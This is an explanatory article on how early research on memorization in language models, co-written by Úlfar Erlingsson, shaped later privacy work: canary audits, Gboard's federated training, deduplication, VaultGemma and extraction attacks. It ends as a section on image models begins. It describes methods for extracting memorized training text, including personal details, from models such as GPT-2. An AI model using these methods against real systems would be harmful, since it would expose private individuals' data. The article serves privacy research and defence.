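# Influence of Úlfar Erlingsson's memorization work on later language-model privacy research

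## The two papers and Erlingsson's part in them

Úlfar Erlingsson, a computer-security researcher, co-wrote two papers on memorization in language models, which occurs when a model stores particular training text closely enough that someone can detect or extract it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted made-up secrets in training data and measured how strongly models memorized them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of passages of unplanted training text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly. Nicholas Carlini was first author of both papers, which appeared in final form in 2019 and 2021.

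Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. After "Mary had a little", a decent model of English gives "lamb" a high probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage, each given the text before it, gives the probability of the whole passage. The model generates new text by repeatedly picking a likely token and appending it. Perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities, and a passage has low perplexity when it is likely under the model.

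Training lowers a model's perplexity on its training text, so the model inevitably memorizes some things, such as how words are spelled. The concern in both papers is unintended memorization, the retention of text that doesn't help the model with its task, such as one person's card number.

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. The usual clue is an oddly low perplexity on that example. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what training produces. If two datasets differ in a single record, the probability that training on one gives a result in any set of possible outcomes is at most e^ε times the probability with the other, plus a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit, and at ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7.

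### Planted secrets and the exposure score

*The Secret Sharer* starts with a simple demonstration. The team added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of the Penn Treebank, a collection of financial news. They trained a small model on this text to predict one character at a time. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the model completed the number, even though they took only the most likely character at each step.

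That shows a leak but does not measure its extent. Raw perplexity is a poor measure, because an ordinary phrase that was not in the training data can easily have lower perplexity than a strange phrase that was. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a three-step test that compares each secret only with other secrets of the same form.

1. *Planting.* The tester fixes a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills the blanks at random and inserts the result into the training data, once or many times. This inserted secret is the canary.
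2. *Training.* The tester trains the model exactly as for real use, with the same architecture, optimizer and number of steps, since such choices can change how much the model memorizes.
3. *Ranking.* The tester computes the perplexity of the canary and of every other value that could have filled the blanks, and sorts them. Rank 1 means that no alternative is more likely than the canary.

In the paper's run, the canary was 281265017, and it ranked first among a billion candidates with a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits. The runner-up differed from it by one digit and scored 18.56 bits. Each additional bit halves the probability, so the canary was about fifteen times as likely as the runner-up.

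Exposure turns the rank into a score. Write R for the set of possible secrets and |R| for its size. Someone guessing blind needs |R|/2 guesses on average, while someone who guesses in the model's order needs as many guesses as the canary's rank. Dividing the first number by the second, taking the base-2 logarithm and dropping a constant gives the definition:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

With nine digits, |R| is 10⁹ and log₂|R| is about 29.9, so a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 19.9, and in the middle of the list it is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Scores for secrets of different lengths are not comparable, because a four-digit PIN can never score above 13.3, however thoroughly the model has memorized it.

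Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so the authors scored a sample and fitted a smooth curve to the perplexities. The fitted estimate can exceed the theoretical maximum, so some reported exposures for nine-digit numbers are above the maximum of 29.9.

A high exposure score would mean little if nobody could extract the secret. Trying every 16-digit card number against a model would have taken an estimated 4,100 GPU-years, so the authors wrote a search that extends the most promising partial numbers first. It needed about 100,000 queries to find a nine-digit canary, instead of a billion. With roughly a billion candidates, extraction always worked above an exposure of 33 and never below 31. The score therefore indicates whether an attacker could extract a secret, if the attacker knows its format and can read the model's probabilities. The authors called the algorithm ill-suited to real-world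 attacks.

Because canaries are artificial, the team also tested real secrets in the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A US regulator had made the emails public with employees' credit card and social security numbers still in them. The team trained one model for each employee who had sent such a secret and tested ten secrets. The search extracted two card numbers and one social security number. It failed to extract a card number with an exposure of 36 but extracted a social security number with an exposure of 32, as expected, since a card number has sixteen digits and a social security number has nine. The sample and the models were small, but the test showed that the search could extract real people's numbers.

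### Which defences worked

*The Secret Sharer* tested whether the models memorized because they had trained for too long, and found that memorization happened earlier. In a run on a twentieth of the news data, exposure rose while the model was still improving on unseen text, peaked at the tenth pass, when performance on that text was best, and did not rise after that. In another run, a single pass over the data made the canary eight times as likely as a random alternative.

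Standard remedies for overtraining did not improve privacy. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, reduced overtraining but did not change exposure. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no statistically significant difference. Quantization, which here meant storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, made the model much smaller than the compressed training data. The canary was still the top-ranked candidate, so a model can evidently memorize an odd sentence even when it is too small to hold its whole training set.

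Differential privacy did work. The team used a training method that caps how far any single example can move the parameters and then adds random noise. With one canary planted once, they got these results:

| Epsilon | Loss on unseen text | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |

The last row is strange because an epsilon of a billion gives no practical privacy guarantee, yet the canary's exposure is only 2.8. The bound at that epsilon is e to the power of a billion, which is too large to limit anything in practice. An exposure of 2.8 puts the canary in about the top seventh of the candidates, which is far too low for extraction.

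Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, supply most of the explanation. Epsilon is an upper bound that must hold in the worst case, and the real privacy loss may be orders of magnitude lower. For a classifier trained with little noise, one method of analysis bounds epsilon at 44,770 and a more refined method bounds it at 100, while their attack on the model showed only that epsilon was at least 0.05. The true value lies somewhere between 0.05 and 100. They also warn that their attacks were simple. The same caution applies to the table above, where a low exposure for one canary, planted once in a small model, is a good sign but falls well short of a guarantee.

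### Recovering text that nobody planted

A canary test suits a developer who controls the training data. An outsider facing a finished model has a harder problem because they do not know what kind of text to look for, as Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, their plain-language account of the second paper. The 2020 attack deals with this by generating a great deal of text first and then identifying which parts the model has copied.

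Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 because its training text came from public web pages, so a successful attack would do little harm. OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, which kept the attackers from accidentally using it. They produced 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long, by each of three methods, 600,000 in all:

- sampling from an empty prompt;
- sampling with the probabilities flattened for the first twenty tokens, so that the openings varied more;
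- prompting with five to ten tokens of text from the team's own scrape of the web.

Sorting the samples by perplexity alone was a weak way of finding copied text. The top of the list filled up with software licences that appear thousands of times online and with loops such as "I love you. I love you", to which language models wrongly assign a high probability. It worked better to look for passages that were *unexpectedly* likely. If a smaller version of GPT-2 also gives a passage a high probability, it is probably just easy text, but if only the large model does, the passage was probably in its training data. An ordinary file compressor, zlib, can replace the smaller model because it shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing. A passage that compresses badly but has low perplexity under GPT-2 is suspicious. Other measures compared the text's perplexity with that of a lower-case copy or used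 the most predictable stretch within the text.

The team paired each of three ways of generating samples with each of six ways of ranking them, giving eighteen combinations. They inspected 100 high-ranking samples from each, 1,800 in total, by searching the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the samples against the original training data. They confirmed 604 as memorized. In the best combination, which used web prompts and ranked samples with the compressor, 67% of the inspected samples were memorized, compared with 9% when samples were generated from an empty prompt and ranked by plain perplexity.

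The 604 memorized samples included news headlines, source code and random identifiers. Forty-six contained the names of individuals outside the news, and sixteen gave private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 copied in at least about 0.1% of the 600,000 samples. People sometimes take this figure for its actual copying rate, but nobody inspected the other 598,200 samples.

### One document, many repetitions

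The paper's most quotable claim is that GPT-2 reproduced text found in just one training document. The paper formally defines a string as *k*-eidetic memorized if some prompt can extract it from the model and it occurs in at most *k* training examples. For GPT-2, one example is one web page, so a string can occur dozens of times on a single page and still count as *k* = 1.

Text memorized from a single document usually appeared in it several times. The paper lists nine random strings, each of which occurs between 10 and 311 times in one document. GPT-2 also went through its training data about twelve times, so it processed even the rarest of the nine roughly 120 times. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, reported that most of the personal details the team traced to one document also occurred several times within it. This repetition doesn't make the leak harmless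 to the person concerned, who has no control over how often a page repeats a phone number. But the leak is weaker evidence than it would be if the text had been seen only once.

The researchers also tested how many repetitions it takes for a model to memorize a text. One page in the training data happened to contain a long list of Reddit links, some repeated hundreds of times and others only a few, which served as natural canaries. The researchers prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the text that precedes such a link, drew 10,000 continuations from each model, and counted a link as memorized if it appeared word for word. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that occurred 33 times or more. The medium model produced half of those links, and the smallest produced none. When the researchers added the first six characters of the link's identifier to the prompt and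 searched more thoroughly, the medium model produced four more links and the smallest produced one, which occurred 359 times.

All of these links come from one page, so 33 is not a general threshold. There is also no firm figure for how much more the largest model memorizes than the smallest. The paper puts it at over 18 times and Carlini at 10 times, but the ratio was bound to be unstable because the small model produced almost nothing. Later measurements built on the finding that larger models memorize more, rather than on the size of the difference.

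The test showed that a model can leak training text without overfitting, which means doing much better on its training text than on new text. Researchers had associated leaks with overfitting. Large models train on huge datasets for a few passes and show hardly any such gap, so many people assumed that they had nothing to leak. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text at every model size. Yet the largest model produced all of the frequently repeated links and the smallest produced none, so the gap does not explain the difference between them.

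The mistake was to reason from an average. A model's average loss over millions of pages can be almost the same on training text and new text, while its loss on a few training strings is abnormally low. It seems fair to say that the model has overfitted to individual strings that appeared hundreds of times in training, but the old belief is still wrong because the standard check would never have revealed this overfitting.

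The second paper also made the remedy, differential privacy, look harder to apply. Differential privacy protects records, and it is unclear what counts as one record on the open web. Wallace and colleagues explain that one person's details may appear on several pages, and that the best protection would require combining those pages into a single record, which nobody knew how to do at scale.

### Erlingsson's contribution

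*The Secret Sharer* lists Erlingsson, then at Google Brain, third of five authors and does not describe what each contributed. The GPT-2 paper has twelve authors and ends with a statement of contributions. Carlini and colleagues list Erlingsson, by then at Apple, among the six people who posed the question of extracting training data from GPT-2 and framed the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can see and wants to get). He is also one of three who advised on the security goals and one of eleven who wrote and edited the text. They do not list him under the definitions of memorization, the attack code or the manual checking. On this evidence, he helped decide what to attack and why it mattered but did not build the attack.

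Erlingsson had earlier co-written RAPPOR (2014), a system for collecting statistics from users under differential privacy. His Google Research page also lists the 2017 paper on PATE, a method in which a "student" model learns from the noisy votes of "teacher" models trained on separate data. The concern that a model may inadvertently store some of its training data appears in that paper's abstract, so it predates *The Secret Sharer*, which added a way to measure such memorization.

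Erlingsson's own statements on memorization date mostly from 2019, when Google released a software library for training with differential privacy. Radebaugh and Erlingsson (2019), in *Introducing TensorFlow Privacy*, wrote that a model's parameters should ideally encode general patterns "rather than facts about specific training examples". They trained two models on financial news, one of them with differential privacy, and examined where the models disagreed. The ordinary model had memorized unusual text, such as a run of random words and a phrase partly in Polish, and the private model had not. A single canary in the training data was enough for the ordinary model to memorize it completely. Radebaugh and Erlingsson suggested that the private model, though it scored slightly worse, might have lost little of value.

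In remarks to the journalist James Vincent, which the blog post *TensorFlow Differential Privacy* reproduces, Erlingsson was less sure that the loss was always harmless. He said that a system trained this way cannot learn anything that happens only once, which creates a tension because the unusual cases may be the relevant ones. He returned to the subject in a conference talk that October. The abstract, in Erlingsson (2019), *TensorFlow Privacy*, begins with the difficulty of distinguishing what a model has learned to generalize from what it has memorized.

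He later moved towards cloud security. Dark Reading's *Úlfar Erlingsson* profile lists him as chief architect at the security company Lacework after his time at Apple, and the Google Research page lists the security of cloud software as his current focus. His co-authors did much of the later research on memorization, so he does not deserve personal credit for everything that followed from the two papers.

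A citation is weak evidence of influence, since researchers also cite papers to fill out a background section. Reuse is much better evidence, because a later study that computes exposure or adopts the papers' definition of extractable text has taken something identifiable from them. It also counts as evidence when a later paper presents the earlier work as its starting point. *Quantifying memorization across neural language models* cites the GPT-2 attack in its introduction as proof that extraction is a practical threat, and sets out to measure what makes memorization worse. Shared authors are a third kind of link. Dawn Song, who worked on both papers, is also an author of the survey of memorization by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025). This shows continuity in the line of research, but it is evidence of Song's part in it rather than Erlingsson's.

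## Experiments that change the training data: canary audits and deduplication

The most direct reuse of *The Secret Sharer* is the canary audit, in which a developer applies the paper's planted-secret test to a new model. Someone who finds a phone number in a finished model's output must determine whether the model copied it or produced it by chance, usually without seeing the training data. A tester who plants a random secret in that data knows how often it appeared and can compare it with secrets drawn the same way but left out. If the model consistently ranks the planted secrets higher, training on them is the cause. Researchers apply the same reasoning to deduplication when they train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the repetitions removed.

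Developers can also use the method to compare ways of training. Carlini and colleagues trained two versions of a model to almost the same accuracy with different settings. After nine insertions, one version had memorized a canary well enough for it to be extracted, while the other had memorized it far less. The results cover only the secrets and conditions that the tester chose, and much of the later research concerns how serious this weakness is.

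### Google's audits of Smart Compose and Gboard

Gmail's Smart Compose suggests how to finish a sentence. Its model was trained on the emails of millions of users and makes suggestions to all of them, so a phrase memorized from one person's email could be suggested to another. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries, phrases of five or seven random words, among about a billion training sequences, inserting some once and others up to 10,000 times. They assumed an attacker knew the first two and last two words of each canary, and ranked its middle against other random words.

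The rarest canaries in the Smart Compose test showed no sign of memorization. Exposure rose with the number of copies but reached only 10 at 10,000 copies, which puts the canary in the top thousandth of comparable phrases. With three unknown words there are at least a trillion such phrases, so about a billion would still rank higher, and the search algorithm did not come close to finding the canary. The amount of data partly explains this, because small models that go through their data many times are trained on each canary far more often. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary after four insertions. Carlini and colleagues concluded that, with limits on what any small group of users contributes, Google could ensure that Smart Compose "was never at risk" of exposing private phrases, but a canary test cannot establish that.

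Google's next audit concerned next-word suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Gboard uses federated learning, in which each phone computes a model update from its own text and a server averages the updates without collecting the text. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) adapted the canary test to simulated federated learning. They planted 90 canaries in posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and changed one part of the training at a time. They counted a canary as memorized if it outranked two million random phrases.

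When posts were shuffled, models memorized 52 to 54 canaries with ordinary training and 65 to 69 with federated averaging. Keeping each user's posts together, as happens naturally on phones, lowered the number to between 37 and 51 with ordinary training and between 19 and 26 with federated averaging. Accuracy hardly changed. Federated averaging therefore reduced memorization only when each user's text stayed together, which would have been hard to discover without controlling the data.

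Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, then tested the real system. They trained a Spanish-language model over about three weeks, in 2,000 rounds of 20,000 phones each. The server limited how much any one phone could change the model and added random noise. Among the real phones, the team mixed 189 synthetic devices carrying 27 canaries, each a phrase of five random words. Every synthetic device held 200 sentences, some or all of them copies of its canary, and took part in training 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone. The team counted a canary as extracted if the model, given the first two words, ranked the full phrase among its five most likely continuations.

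| Devices sharing the canary | Copies on each device | Expected appearances in training | Canaries extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,150 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 14 | 16,100 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,600 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 920,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 3 of 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 3,680,000 | 3 of 3 |

The number of devices evidently mattered a lot. The model saw some canaries about 230,000 times from a single device and did not memorize them, but it memorized all three that it saw about 257,600 times from sixteen devices. A cap on each device's influence should have this effect. The row for four devices with 200 copies looks odd because more copies led to fewer extractions, but this may be chance, since there were only three canaries per row and one training run.

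Although the training used techniques from differential privacy, the team claimed no formal guarantee. The proof required the server to pick phones uniformly at random from a population of known size, but in practice the server could choose only from phones that were idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. If the assumptions had held for the estimated four million phones, epsilon would have been about 5.4.

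Google later adopted a training algorithm that doesn't need uniform sampling. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) dates the first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee to February 2022. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty such models and a requirement that all future Gboard language models have a guarantee. In US English, the private model predicted words about as well as the non-private one it replaced. For the seven models that re-rank candidate words during typing, epsilon was between 5.1 and 9.6. These bounds are loose, since e⁹ is about 8,000, but they cover all the text a device contributes rather than a single sentence.

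Gboard's test came from *The Secret Sharer*, but there is no good evidence that the paper brought about the later policy. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge taking their test from it. Xu and colleagues also credit it with the technique behind the 2020 audit, but they attribute the formal guarantees to the new algorithm. Zhang and colleagues do not cite it. Erlingsson has a smaller connection to the policy, because Xu and colleagues released their code in TensorFlow Privacy, the library he helped introduce in 2019.

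### Canaries that understate leakage

Developers of much larger models also adopted canary tests, and Google's 2023 report on its language model PaLM 2 includes one. According to Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, such reports used thousands of random-token canaries and found little memorization. Meanwhile, other researchers kept extracting real training text from large models. Panda and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of text, since attackers report whatever leaks most easily, while developers plant random canaries without knowing whether a model would memorize other text more readily.

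They tested this by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on a specific dataset. Each canary was an ordinary passage followed by a one-token secret. The secret was either random or deliberately unusual, such as a very rare token or a new one added to the model's vocabulary. The team measured the share of planted canaries that membership inference could detect while wrongly flagging 1% of the canaries left out of training. In one half-billion-parameter model, the share was 4.2% with random secrets and 49.6% with unusual ones.

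The choice of canary also affects audits of differential privacy, where a successful attack establishes a lower bound on epsilon. For GPT-2 models trained with an epsilon of 4, random canaries gave an average lower bound of 0.09 and new tokens gave 0.97. An auditor relying on random canaries could easily have concluded that the models leaked almost nothing.

The understatement in earlier reports may be smaller than these figures suggest. In the largest GPT-2, Panda and colleagues detected 56% of one-token secrets made from rare tokens and 43% of those made from random tokens, but the gap narrowed to 59% and 56% with eight-token secrets. The canaries in the PaLM 2 report had fifty-token secrets. New tokens are also an artificial worst case, because they cannot occur in anything a user writes.

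In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) credit *The Secret Sharer* with introducing canaries for measuring unintended memorization. They generate their own canaries with a language model set to pick unlikely words more often. The results are odd enough to detect but still resemble real text. How odd they should be depends on how many parameters the fine-tuning adjusts and on the attack, so no single worst-case canary works for every audit.

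The approach fits some data badly. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, studied models that predict where a person will go next. They call exposure a standard diagnostic for language models, but it assumes that a secret is unusual and irrelevant to the task. A person's daily route is private, but it is also what such a model has to learn. In some settings, up to 85% of training routes showed strong signs of memorization, and the team's scores for individual routes did not correlate with the model's exposure score.

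### The same secret, different scores

In October 2026, OpenAI researchers found a more basic problem by keeping the secrets fixed and changing how they appeared in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to classify questions from bank customers. (Thakkar had also worked on the Gboard audit.) They made 64 canaries, each pairing an invented customer name with a four-digit code. The name was added to a question, and the code was always included in the answer the model was trained to give. In one version of the training data, the question also included the code, and in the other, "[redacted]" replaced it. The team measured exposure with the code hidden from the question, so the model could score well only if it had memorized which code belonged to which customer.

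Median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions when the code was visible in training, compared with about 1 expected by chance. Hiding the code in training raised median exposure to the maximum of 13.29 by 16 repetitions, so the typical canary ranked first among all 10,000 possible codes.

When the code is visible, the model can answer correctly by copying it, so learning to link the code to the customer does little to reduce the training loss. The researchers checked this by showing the first model a different code at test time, and it always copied the new code. They also trained a version in which a rule turned the digits in the question into names of fruit. The question still contained all the information, but in a form harder to copy, and exposure generally fell between the levels for visible and hidden codes. A model that reads screenshots showed the same pattern. Its median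 exposure was 1.39 after 128 repetitions with the code visible, but reached the maximum after four repetitions with the code hidden.

The timing of the canaries mattered too. The team inserted each canary eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of the bank model's training. They repeated the test with two schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model's parameters.

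| Learning rate | Median exposure, first fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling during training | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the model best memorized the canaries it saw last, presumably because less training followed that could overwrite them. When the learning rate falls towards the end, late examples barely change the model, and the order reverses. A tester who planted canaries only at the end of such a run would find almost no memorization.

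Other canaries in the data can also change the result. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the run appeared four times, but reached 13.29 in a run where the number of repetitions varied between canaries. The cause is still unclear. Carlini and colleagues had found that the exact format of a canary made little difference in practice, but these other choices can affect whether a test finds anything.

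A high score in a canary audit is much stronger evidence of memorization than a low score is of its absence. If a planted secret ranks first among 10,000 candidates, the model has almost certainly memorized it. If it ranks in the middle, the model may still have memorized other secrets, or might have memorized this one had it appeared at another time or in another form. The attack may also have been too weak. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and varying the timing and the other canaries. They studied only fine-tuning with artificial codes and make no claim about the absolute risk to real records.

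The two Google audits hold up fairly well against these findings. Their canaries were random words that the model could not copy from the surrounding text. Both audits also mixed canaries repeated different numbers of times, which would, if anything, probably raise the scores. Panda and colleagues' objection is more serious for these audits, since the models may have memorized other kinds of text more easily than random words.

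### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes text from the real training data instead of adding to it. The GPT-2 paper had recommended it, and Lee, Ippolito and colleagues tested it in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). They trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4, a large collection of web text. The first version was the full collection. For the second, they removed documents that nearly duplicated others, and for the third, they deleted any string of 50 tokens that occurred more than once. Both kinds of deduplication reduced memorization. According to *Merlin* (2026), a later paper on removing duplicates from the text given to a model, deleting repeated strings reduced word-for-word memorization by about a factor of ten.

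Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested privacy attacks on models trained on C4 and on deduplicated C4. The models trained on deduplicated text were much less vulnerable, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, treats the result as establishing that duplication causes privacy risk. This is better evidence than the repeated Reddit links in GPT-2's training data, which showed only that repetition and memorization were correlated. Deleting repeats also changes the size and mix of the dataset, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but those changes alone seem unlikely to explain a tenfold drop in vulnerability.

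Both papers included contributors to the GPT-2 attack (Lee, Carlini, Wallace and Raffel), but Erlingsson was not an author of either paper. Deduplication spread quickly. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a report on an open-source model, found only two known larger models, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, that clearly had not used it, although some developers disclosed too little to tell. Privacy was one of several reasons for deduplication, which can also make models better.

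Deduplication does not remove every repetition. *Quantifying memorization across neural language models* retested Lee's three models and confirmed that deduplication helped, but noted that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a training dataset built from FineWeb, a web collection whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, but passages still repeated within and across documents. The GneissWeb team deleted passages that repeated word for word, but it searched the data in separate parts, so copies in different parts could survive.

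Near-copies, which differ by a few words, are harder to find than exact copies and matter nearly as much. *Merlin* cites a 2024 study by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye in which near-copies contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore count near-copies as part of the training data. Otherwise, a tester may conclude that a model was never trained on a passage when its training data contained many near-copies.

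### VaultGemma and the limits of a guarantee

Differential privacy limits the effect of a record whether or not anyone has spotted its duplicates, but the limit weakens as copies accumulate. The largest test so far is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Copies of a sequence count as separate records, so epsilon can grow to 10 for a passage that appears in five sequences, which raises the factor e^ε from about 7 to about 22,000.

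Google tested VaultGemma for discoverable memorization, which occurs when a model is given a passage from its training data and correctly produces the text that follows. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no memorization, even when they allowed differences of up to 10%. Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all showed some. Differential privacy also made the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, against 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size, and Google compared its overall ability to that of models from about five years earlier.

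In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi replied in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test had probably missed the text most likely to leak. A random sample of training data consists mostly of passages that occur once, and models rarely memorize those. Diwan and colleagues instead took 15,000 passages from a benchmark based on the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each passage occurred at least five times there, and its first half had only one possible continuation. After filtering, 14,460 remained.

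| Model | Completed exactly | Completed with under 10% difference |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma's rate of exact completions rose to 9.8% with five attempts per passage. Diwan and colleagues also sent it 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people, but the researchers say this does not prove memorization.

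Diwan and colleagues' results show that "no detectable memorization" depended heavily on which passages Google tested. They do not contradict the formal guarantee, which is weak for text with many copies. But VaultGemma's training data is not public, so, unlike researchers running a canary audit, Diwan and colleagues could not check how often their passages occurred in it, or whether the model could have completed some of them without having seen them.

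Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 2 or Llama 3.2 does not isolate the effect of differential privacy. VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than Gemma 2, which was trained on similar data but is twice the size, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. Google could measure the effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with differential privacy and one without, on data containing canaries repeated different numbers of times. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tester can repeat artificial canaries without putting any real person's data at greater risk.

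## Extraction from finished language and image models

Researchers who had no part in training a model can only query it and look for training text in its output, as in the GPT-2 attack. If a long and unusual passage comes out word for word, the model has almost certainly stored it, but it may also have stored text that doesn't come out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) could extract no training passages from some of the models they trained. Using membership inference, they could still distinguish training passages from new ones, with a score as high as 0.97, where 0.5 means guessing.

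The result also depends on whether the tester has the training data. The test for discoverable memorization, which Google ran on VaultGemma, requires it because the tester must supply the true preceding passage. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) use the term "extractable memorization" for what someone without that data can recover. They compared the two on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and public training data. In their sample, GPT-J completed 5,010 passages correctly when given the true opening. Only 1,799 of these also appeared when the researchers prompted it with random snippets of Wikipedia, even after several hundred billion tokens of output. Another 618 passages appeared only with the random snippets, probably because the first test accepted only the model's top choice at each step.

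### From hundreds of passages to a rate

The 604 samples from the GPT-2 attack gave little idea of how much the model had memorized in total. *Quantifying memorization across neural language models* (2022) estimated a rate, using GPT-J and three smaller models from the same family, GPT-Neo, all trained on the Pile. The researchers, again led by Carlini, measured discoverable memorization and required the model to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. They did not use the measures from the two earlier papers because exposure suits only specially made secrets and takes thousands of computations for each one, and the *k*-eidetic definition is less useful for estimating a total.

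"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" estimated from a random sample of the Pile that GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of its training data. The paper also used a second sample with far more repeated text than the Pile as a whole, made up of equal numbers of passages from each band of repetition counts, up to about 900 copies. This sample shows what increases memorization, though its rates are a poor guide to the Pile overall. A tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share that GPT-J reproduced from 33% to 65%. Models also memorized passages with more copies more often, as in the test with repeated Reddit links, but here the evidence came from about half a million passages.

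Larger models are also better at guessing, which could have produced the same trend without memorization. The researchers therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Guessing therefore explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's score.

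Larger models also memorized more within the T5 and OPT families, but size was a poor guide to memorization when comparing models from different developers. T5, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, memorized much less than GPT-Neo. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times, against 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. The 66-billion-parameter model in Meta's OPT family memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data and used only part of the Pile, and the researchers could not tell which difference mattered.

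GPT-2 had memorized far more than the 604 samples suggested, and the 2020 attack had apparently worked much better than anyone could confirm by hand. Nasr and colleagues had the model generate a billion tokens and automatically compared the output with nine terabytes of web text from four public training datasets. They found 165,628 different 50-token strings that matched exactly. They chose 50 tokens because recent news articles, apart from direct quotations, never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with an older training dataset.

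### How much a model can store

A model can still hold only a small part of a large training set. Morris and colleagues estimated the limit by training small models on random strings of tokens. Such strings have no general patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. These models had at most 20 million parameters. If the figure holds for larger ones, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text for one recent model of that size is about 7 terabytes.

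Morris and colleagues also argue that producing a passage does not prove a model memorized it, since a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum. They trained models on real text with every duplicate removed. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than new ones, so the researchers attributed all the remaining successes to general ability.

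This objection is a good reason to run a control like the one with GPT-2. It is weak when the extracted text is a random identifier or a stranger's phone number, which a model could not produce from general ability alone. The experiment also excluded repeated text, which models memorize most easily, so it does not contradict the high rates for repeated passages in GPT-J.

### Image models

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and adjusting the model until it can predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, usually guided by a written prompt.

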